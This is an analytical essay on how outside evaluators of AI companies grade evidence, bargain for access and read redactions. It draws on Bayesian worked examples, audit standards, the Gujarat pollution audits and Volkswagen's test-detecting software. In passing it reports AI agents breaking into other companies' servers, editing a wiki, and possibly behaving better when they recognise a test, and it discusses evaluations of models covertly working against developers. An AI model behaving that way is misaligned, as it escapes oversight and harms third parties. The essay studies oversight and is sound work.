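### Grading the source and the content separately

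Intelligence analysts often depend on sources who may be lying and whom they can't question again. NATO countries use the Admiralty Code, which dates from the Second World War and gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can yet judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for content that nobody can judge.

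An evaluator might give Hugging Face a B, for "usually reliable". Its dates for the attack would get a 1 because they match OpenAI's records, but its guess about the motive might get only a 5. An anonymous leaker would start at F, but the leaker's memo could get a 2, for "probably true", if it fit well with other documents.

In practice, analysts tend to give matching grades such as A1 or B2, which suggests that a source's reputation affects how they judge the content. The code also doesn't specify how much a B2 report should change anyone's mind. When US Army captains used the grades in two different tasks, their answers did not clearly agree in about a third of cases.

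### A worked example

Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change an evaluator's mind. In terms of odds, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a statement is true before the evaluator considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the statement is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the statement is false. The evidence supports the statement if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

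Evaluators can estimate those chances only if the claim is precise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are far too general to confirm or disprove. Suppose a developer makes a narrower claim, that an update has stopped its coding agent from deleting files outside the folder it is working in. The evaluator has a clean test through the API, forty complaints that users posted after the update, and a leaked memo in which an engineer writes that the agent is still deleting files. This example and the numbers that follow are invented.

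About one in five of the developer's earlier fixes failed, so the prior odds that the fault remains are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The fault used to appear in one request in 500. If it still does, there is about a 14 per cent chance that it won't appear in any of 1,000 test requests. The evaluator raises this to 20 per cent because the fault might survive only in the developer's app, which the test didn't cover. If the fix worked, the test would never show the fault, so the likelihood ratio for a test that finds no fault is 0.2.

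The evaluator judges that forty separate complaints are 50 times as likely if the fault remains as if it has been fixed. Even after a fix, a few users would run an old version or misunderstand what the agent did, but forty would be surprising. The memo gets a ratio of only 4, because it might be a forgery or describe the agent before the update. The odds that the fault remains are then 0.25 × 0.2 × 50 × 4 = 10, a probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

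The evaluator then reads the complaints more carefully and finds that all forty repeat the same screenshot from one viral post. A single post like that could easily appear after a successful fix, so its ratio is only 1.5:

| | Forty separate users | One viral post |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds that the fault remains | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ratio for the clean API test | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ratio for the complaints | 50 | 1.5 |
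| Ratio for the leaked memo | 4 | 4 |
| Posterior odds | 10 | 0.3 |
| Probability that the fault remains | 91 per cent | 23 per cent |

An evaluator who gave each of the forty posts a ratio of 1.5 and multiplied the ratios would get about 11 million from one screenshot. Multiplying is valid only if the items are independent of each other both if the fault remains and if it doesn't. The memo may not be independent either. If the engineer wrote it after seeing the viral post and had no other evidence, it adds almost nothing, and the probability falls to 7 per cent.

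Because the ratios are guesses, the evaluator should try others. Halving or doubling the memo's ratio gives a result between 13 and 38 per cent if the complaints came from the viral post, and between 83 and 95 per cent if they came from separate users. In this example, finding out where the complaints came from matters much more than settling the memo's exact weight.

If the forty users are separate, the complaints conflict with the clean test, and the evaluator shouldn't hide that conflict behind a single probability. Both audit standards require auditors to do more work when their sources disagree. Here the obvious next step is to repeat the test in the app.

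### When does silence count as evidence?

Suppose a channel would reveal an existing fault with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the likelihood ratio for the fault is 1 − d. An evaluator who started from even odds would then lower the probability of a fault to about 5 per cent if the channel catches 95 per cent of such faults, but only to 49 per cent if it catches 5 per cent of them.

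Auditors are similarly cautious about silence. They sometimes write to a company's customers and ask them to reply only if a balance is wrong, but the PCAOB doesn't accept a lack of replies as sufficient evidence by itself. The customers may never have read the letter. A refusal is more informative because it shows that someone read the question, and the FRC counts management's refusal to provide a requested statement as audit evidence.

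For a public test, d depends on the number of requests, as the rule of three shows, and on how closely they resemble the requests that trigger the fault. It also depends on whether the model behaves better when it recognises a test, a risk Apollo Research (2026) warns about. If it does, more requests of the same kind would not make a clean result much more convincing.

A test can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in concluding that such evaluators are necessary, but its point about timing is correct. A clean test result just before release would have been no evidence that the developer's agents had behaved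 well during training and internal testing.

A lack of reports in an incident database is usually weak evidence that no failures occurred, because most failures never reach the press. A month with no reports in California's record of self-driving collisions would be much stronger evidence, because companies have to report collisions. Where two independent records exist, capture-recapture can give a rough estimate of d.

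For leaks, d is probably small, because somebody has to know about the fault and be willing to risk their job. An evaluator also has no good way to measure d. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers probably made a lack of leaks from the company even weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Deliberate distortion

A developer can prepare for a test or hand over only the records that suit it. Evaluators can make preparation harder by writing new questions and sending them from ordinary accounts. The best check on the records is a copy that someone else holds, such as a customer's logs or an earlier version of a company filing.

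Competitors might post complaints under false names, pay for a test designed to embarrass a rival, or control the evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The rules require evaluators to disclose part ownership by a competitor, but don't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Readers should therefore check who owns and funds an evaluator. If the test is public, they can also rerun it, since a genuine failure should recur regardless of who paid for the original test.

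Campaigners are more likely to select evidence than to invent it. The group that photographed xAI's turbines from the air, for example, chose when to fly. Such evidence can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how common a problem is. For the same reason, the PCAOB doesn't let auditors who pick items because they look suspicious project the results to the whole account. An evaluator should ask campaigners for the results of all their attempts, including the ones that found nothing, and repeat the observation at a randomly chosen time.

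One person with a language model can now write forty fake complaints in forty different styles, so varied wording no longer suggests separate authors. An evaluator can look for evidence that is harder to fake in bulk, such as original session logs, links to shared chats, or accounts with years of ordinary activity, although people can buy old accounts. The evaluator can also contact a few randomly chosen complainants and ask what happened without suggesting the answer.

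The possibility of fake complaints also gives developers an excuse to dismiss real ones. An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute over whether a complaint is real by reproducing the fault.

### The channels compared

| Channel | What it can establish | Main error | Who can distort it | Delay and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often the public model fails on chosen requests | Test requests differ from real use | The developer | Hours to weeks; from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands |
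| Users' reports | Kinds of failure that occur in real use | Unknown total use; many posts about one event | Anyone with an account | Days; cheap to collect, slow to verify |
| Incident databases | Earlier cases of a failure | Gaps and duplicates | Editors and the sources they rely on | Days to months; usually free |
| Other companies' logs | What an agent did on their servers, and when | Wrong guesses about who did it and why | The company, or an intruder with deep access | Days to weeks if the company cooperates; little money |
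| Traces on public websites | What agents wrote or changed there | Blaming the wrong developer | Pranksters | Often months; volunteers' time |
| Aerial and satellite images | The size of a site, and which machines are hot | Wide margins; one moment in time | Whoever chooses the time and place | Days to weeks; images and analysts' time |
| Purchasing records | What a public body asked for, tested and used | Missing or withheld files | Officials and suppliers | A month to several years; mostly staff time |
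| Court records | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Lawyers choose what to show | Either side | Months to years; cheap to read, expensive to obtain by suing |
| Company filings | What a company tells investors under legal liability | Omissions and vague warnings | The company | On the company's timetable; free |
| Leaks | Internal rules, results and disputes | Missing context; outdated drafts | Leakers and forgers | Unpredictable; legal fees and danger to the source |
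| Developer-granted access | How unreleased models behave and how staff use them | Selective disclosure | The developer | Weeks to years; often hundreds of thousands of dollars or more |

Evaluators gain most by combining channels with different weaknesses. The FRC notes that auditors ordinarily get more assurance from consistent evidence of different kinds, or from different sources, than from the same items considered separately. Two API tests could both miss a fault that occurs only in the app, but an API test and a customer's server logs are much less likely to fail for the same reason. A user's post and a database entry may look like two sources even when the database's editor wrote the entry from the post.

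### Showing what a finding rests on

By September 2026, several developers had promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from a Washington think tank, raises the question of how to make the results useful. The investigation at OpenAI illustrates the difference between access and evidence. The investigators had access from the first day but got most of the transcripts only after pointing out that the data were incomplete. A reader who knew only that they had access couldn't have known how much evidence supported their conclusions.

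Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to disclose this. An audit card covers six subjects:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose;
- how they did it;
- what access, time, money and computing power they had;
- who chose and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections.

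Throughout the card, evaluators also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They gave each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. Access and resources averaged 0.35, with 13 reports giving no information and none giving a full account. Selection and payment averaged 0.15, with 17 reports giving no information. Because the scores measure only disclosure, a team could do poor work and still score well by describing it honestly.

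*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for similar disclosures about methods, access, terms and conflicts of interest. Cotra wants evaluators to go further and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and it would be harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. Cotra, who co-wrote the report on the Hugging Face break-in, acknowledges that it described the investigators' methods but left out their prompts and code.

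In the example of the deleted files, the evaluator would disclose on an audit card that the API test didn't cover the app and that the forty complaints came from one post. The memo is harder to disclose because describing it in detail could expose the person who leaked it. The evaluator can instead publish two estimates of the chance that the fault remains, 23 per cent with the memo and 7 per cent without it, so that readers who distrust anonymous documents can use the lower figure.

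## Do independent sources strengthen an auditor's hand?

An audit card lists the terms an evaluator accepted, but evaluators usually have to accept some terms to get access. For example, METR's need for good relations with companies influenced its four-company pilot. METR acknowledged in its May 2026 report that it had also tried not to invite obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety, although customers and regulators might have found them very useful. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

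Wijk and colleagues admitted to a similar concern in their August report on the Hugging Face attack. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI.

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so money doesn't explain either admission. But if METR offends a company, it may not be invited back. In theory, an evaluator with good evidence of its own should have less to fear from losing an invitation.

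### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

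Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

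Anthropic is also working with Accenture, the consultancy that helped build Rotterdam's welfare model. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that how to fund them is unsettled.

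On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms:

| Evaluator | What it is to examine at OpenAI | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence and must confirm most staff statements |
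| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and probably the company's monitoring | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

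In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research explains that it plans to send six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that an agent broke into another company's server in August. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo needs proof from elsewhere, which could come from the other company's logs. This requirement has a good purpose, since financial auditors don't rely on staff's word alone either. But unless Apollo can find another source, it gives OpenAI considerable control over what its employees can tell the public through Apollo.

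Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December for its pilot assessment with OpenAI and takes no payment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full, unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

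Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the agents' edits to the German wiki, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

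The first dispute came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders would need the full agreement to judge who is right. They know about the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on the right to discuss the assignment's limits.

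### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

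In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

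Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen all of it were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more harmful, because other scientists might have had something to add. If the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, a trusted evaluator's summary might have been enough.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

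On 27 November, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason to withhold the material from the public but not from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

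### Bargaining over what the public sees

A negotiator's outside option is what they can still achieve without an agreement. For an evaluator, this is mainly what it could publish without the company's help.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator with full access would find 100 important facts about a developer's safety. The two sides negotiate how many the evaluator may publish, and the evaluator wants to publish as many as possible. The developer gains credibility worth 80 points from an outside report but loses one point for each published fact, so it won't accept more than 80. If the evaluator could publish 20 facts without a deal, using public tests, court files and other companies' logs, it won't accept fewer than 20. Any number between 20 and 80 leaves both sides better off than no deal.

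Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to predict where in that range they will settle. In this example, they choose the s that maximises

(s − a)(80 − s − c)

Here a is the number of facts the evaluator could publish alone, and c is the developer's payoff if there is no deal. The solution is s = (80 + a − c)/2. The evaluator's evidence can affect both a and c:

| Situation | a | c | Facts published |
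|---|---|---|---|
| Weak outside evidence | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Strong outside evidence | 50 | 0 | 65 |
| Strong outside evidence that would also embarrass the developer | 50 | −10 | 70 |
| Weak outside evidence, and a rival evaluator would accept 30 facts | 20 | 50 | 25 |

In the last case, the developer could get its 80 points of credibility from the rival while losing only 30, so it would be 50 points better off without the first evaluator. Competition between evaluators therefore helps the developer unless readers notice the difference in terms. If they gave the rival's report only 40 points of credibility, c would fall to 10 and the first evaluator could publish 45 facts. Shared minimum conditions make the difference easier to notice. One example is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for disclosing terms, which Transluce plans to follow.

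The same numbers help explain why METR worries about its next invitation. Suppose a harsh report would cut the chance of being invited back from 90 to 60 per cent. With weak outside evidence, an invitation gives the evaluator 30 extra facts (50 instead of 20), so by writing the harsh report it would lose 0.3 × 30 = 9 facts on average. With strong outside evidence, an invitation adds only 15 facts and the average loss is 4.5, so the evaluator still has a reason to be tactful, but it is half as strong.

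Nash's formula may exaggerate the benefit of modest outside evidence. In another model of bargaining, the two sides take turns making offers, and a threat to walk away matters only if the side making it would do better by leaving. Without outside options, they would split the 80 points equally and the evaluator would publish 40 facts. Being able to publish 20 alone would change nothing, because the evaluator wouldn't give up 40 for 20. Being able to publish 50 alone would raise the deal to 50. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions on pairs of people bargaining over a small sum of money, and the second model fitted better. If this model also describes evaluators and developers, a few user complaints won't improve an evaluator's terms. The evaluator would need enough outside evidence that it would rather publish its own report than sign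 a bad contract.

An evaluator must also avoid signing away its right to use independent evidence. After signing a confidentiality agreement, it may struggle to prove that a finding came from public sources. Before signing, it can publish its outside findings or deposit a dated copy with someone else. It can also ask for a clause that excludes those findings from the agreement.

The effect of outside evidence on actual negotiations is rarely clear. The September promises followed public accounts of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI also had a competitor's promise to match. The investigation of the attack is a clearer case of leverage, because OpenAI supplied most of the transcripts only after the investigators called the data incomplete in their draft. OpenAI may have wanted a better report, but the investigators could also publish that limitation, which gave OpenAI another reason to help.

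### Reading a refusal

When a company refuses access or redacts evidence, readers have to guess why. Two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why such a company might end up disclosing anyway.

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it or stay silent, but can't lie. If all of them stay silent, the public assumes an average of 50, so every developer with a score above 50 has a reason to publish it. The silent ones then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until only the developers with the lowest scores are silent, and the public correctly assumes the worst about them.

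This argument depends on several conditions that often fail for AI companies. One is that disclosure must not harm the developer. If publishing sets a developer back 15 points because rivals learn from it, a developer with score t gains by publishing only if t − 15 is more than t/2, the average score of the silent developers. Everyone below 30 therefore stays silent. Anthropic's reason for its redactions is a harm of this kind. An outsider would find it difficult to judge whether the harm is as large as the company thinks, so METR's right to call a redaction unjustified is valuable.

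The public also has to know that the company has something to disclose. If half of all developers never ran the test, a developer with a poor result can pretend to be one of them. In the same model, every developer that scores below about 41 can hide its result. If only one in ten has no result, that threshold falls to about 24. Independent sources can help without revealing the result. For instance, a government contract that requires a supplier to run a safety test makes it hard for the supplier to suggest that no results exist.

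People must also be able to tell when a company has refused or withdrawn. METR's pilot let companies leave without any public record, so nobody could hold a withdrawal against them. The agreements with Apollo and Transluce are better in this respect because both evaluators can report refusals.

Even when people know that someone is withholding information, they may not be suspicious enough. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some players received a number that they could reveal or hide. They tended to hide low numbers, and the players who had to guess the hidden numbers guessed too high unless they got repeated feedback. Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) examines sales of American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory.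 When labels were voluntary, all the low-fat dressings had them, but many of the fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share after labels became compulsory, so some buyers had evidently not realised what a missing label meant.

An evaluator can't rely on readers to draw the right conclusion when evidence is missing, so it should state what it asked for, who refused and which conclusions the missing evidence might have changed.

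### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to its pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who could lose the work by reporting a violation.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate technical teams repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants,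 a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the old rules reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements from back-checks put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the fall came from the heaviest polluters.

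Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if the plants had still paid the auditors. Back-checks might have worked by themselves, or only because auditors with bad results could lose money.

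The experiment supports using independent evidence to check auditors as well as companies. METR already refuses payment, but AI companies still choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back, much as the plants could. A regulator or an industry body could assign evaluators instead, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their tests, using the public interface where possible. Transluce can publish results only about released models. This is a serious restriction, but it lets outsiders check at least some of its findings.

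The comparison has limits. Anyone with the right instrument can measure the dust in a chimney, while experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. The factories also faced a regulator that could penalise them, which may explain why the worst polluters changed most.

More inspections don't always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, in which the same four economists doubled how often the regulator inspected a group of plants. The extra inspections were random, and compliance rose only slightly. The economists think this was because random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the regulator's staff chose. Back-checks need random selection to measure an auditor's honesty, but an evaluator looking for the worst failures should follow the best leads, including those from users and other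 companies.

### Road tests and Volkswagen's admission

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, around California with portable instruments attached to their exhausts. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned the tests and expected the cars to do well. Both Volkswagens had passed emissions tests in a state laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

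The engineers didn't need Volkswagen's help, and the company couldn't change their readings or stop them from publishing. But in their report, published in May 2014 without naming the manufacturers, they couldn't explain why the cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled almost 500,000 cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's Air Resources Board tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much.

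The Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models for sale until it explained the results. On 3 September 2015, the company admitted to them that its software detected emissions tests and turned down the pollution controls at other times.

A small outside team of engineers found the problem, but Volkswagen explained it only under pressure from regulators who could keep its new cars off the market. Publicity alone had not been enough, and the company had offered excuses for about 16 months. Evaluators who find that a chatbot behaves worse in public than in its developer's tests would, much like the engineers, have no way to see the cause.

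In the United States, no agency has to certify an AI model before a company sells it. The EU's AI Act comes closer to such a check by letting the European Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a serious risk. Evidence from outside evaluators could therefore lead to an examination that the developer can't refuse, though these powers have applied only since August 2026.

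Companies sometimes give way to publicity alone. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares soon after Vox exposed it, and Anthropic stopped silently degrading answers about AI research after criticism. Both companies gave up fairly little. A company will probably resist much longer when a finding threatens an important product, as it did at Volkswagen.

### How developers might respond

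Stronger outside evidence might make developers more secretive. A company could remove technical details from its API, ban more testers, publish fewer incidents or restrict what its staff say. Korbak and colleagues believe their dismissal by OpenAI has made former coworkers afraid to speak, including to outside safety groups. After California cited OpenAI's October report against it in court, other companies may have concluded that it is safer not to write such reports.

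Some of these responses would be expensive for a developer, because paying customers need the public interface and many of them use the same features as evaluators. A developer also can't delete logs held by a company that its agents attacked, or stop a city from releasing a contract. It can much more easily silence staff and stop voluntary reports, so an evaluator that embarrasses a company over something minor could lose more evidence than it gains.

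Evaluators can reduce this risk by treating openness as a point in a company's favour. Suppose company A publishes 30 incidents and outsiders find two more, while company B publishes none and outsiders find ten. An evaluator who counts every incident will rank A worse, by 32 to 10, even though A left out fewer of the known incidents. If the companies and the searches were similar, B's reporting is less reliable, and the evaluator should say so. Laws that require every company to report the same kinds of incidents would help more, because a company would gain nothing by disclosing the least.

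A harder objection is that outside evidence rarely covers the models that matter most. Anthropic's acceleration and OpenAI's largest training runs happen in private. Agents occasionally leave traces on other people's websites, and investors' documents mention some internal developments, but evaluators can't plan a study around chance disclosures. On such questions, an evaluator may have almost no evidence without the company's help, and excellent evidence about the public chatbot won't improve its bargaining position.

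An evaluator can use outside evidence to judge how far to trust a company's claims that the evaluator can't check. If a company's public claims about its released model repeatedly fail outside tests, an evaluator has good reason to demand more proof of its claims about internal models. Passing those tests is weaker evidence that the internal claims are reliable, since a company that knows outsiders can test its public product will take more care with its claims about that product.

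### A few insiders or many outsiders

Some critics doubt that embedded evaluators can be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside large banks, because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

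Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold. That disagreement suggests that METR can still criticize Anthropic publicly despite its friendships, though the two agreed on the larger question of catastrophic risk. The objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports is valuable only while METR has access and something to report.

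Defenders of embedded access answer that nobody can assess the most serious risks from outside. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. It also argues that an evaluator can read sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets. Evaluators who work with several developers can pool their expertise, but only if such assessments become normal throughout the industry. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

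An auditor's strength also depends on how many people it can put to work. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to about half a year of one person's work, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI would amount to about two years, while thousands of people build and run the systems these teams are examining. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

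Many outside evaluators can find more faults than a few can, provided that they don't all run similar tests. If ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a fault, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If all ten send similar questions to the same API, the probability could be much closer to 10 per cent. If the fault occurs only in an unreleased model and leaves no trace elsewhere, the probability is zero, however many groups there are. An embedded team of six might find that fault in a week, but if the company persuades the team to leave it out of the report, the public won't hear about it from anyone else.

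It would be sensible for embedded evaluators to examine internal models and practices, and for outsiders to repeat whatever they can on the public version. Outsiders can also give the embedded team leads that the host company didn't choose, such as a server log or a cluster of complaints. When no outsider can repeat a finding, the closest equivalent to a Gujarat back-check is a check by a second team with access to the same records. METR and Apollo are both due to examine training at OpenAI, so they could check each other's work where their assignments overlap, if OpenAI lets them compare notes.
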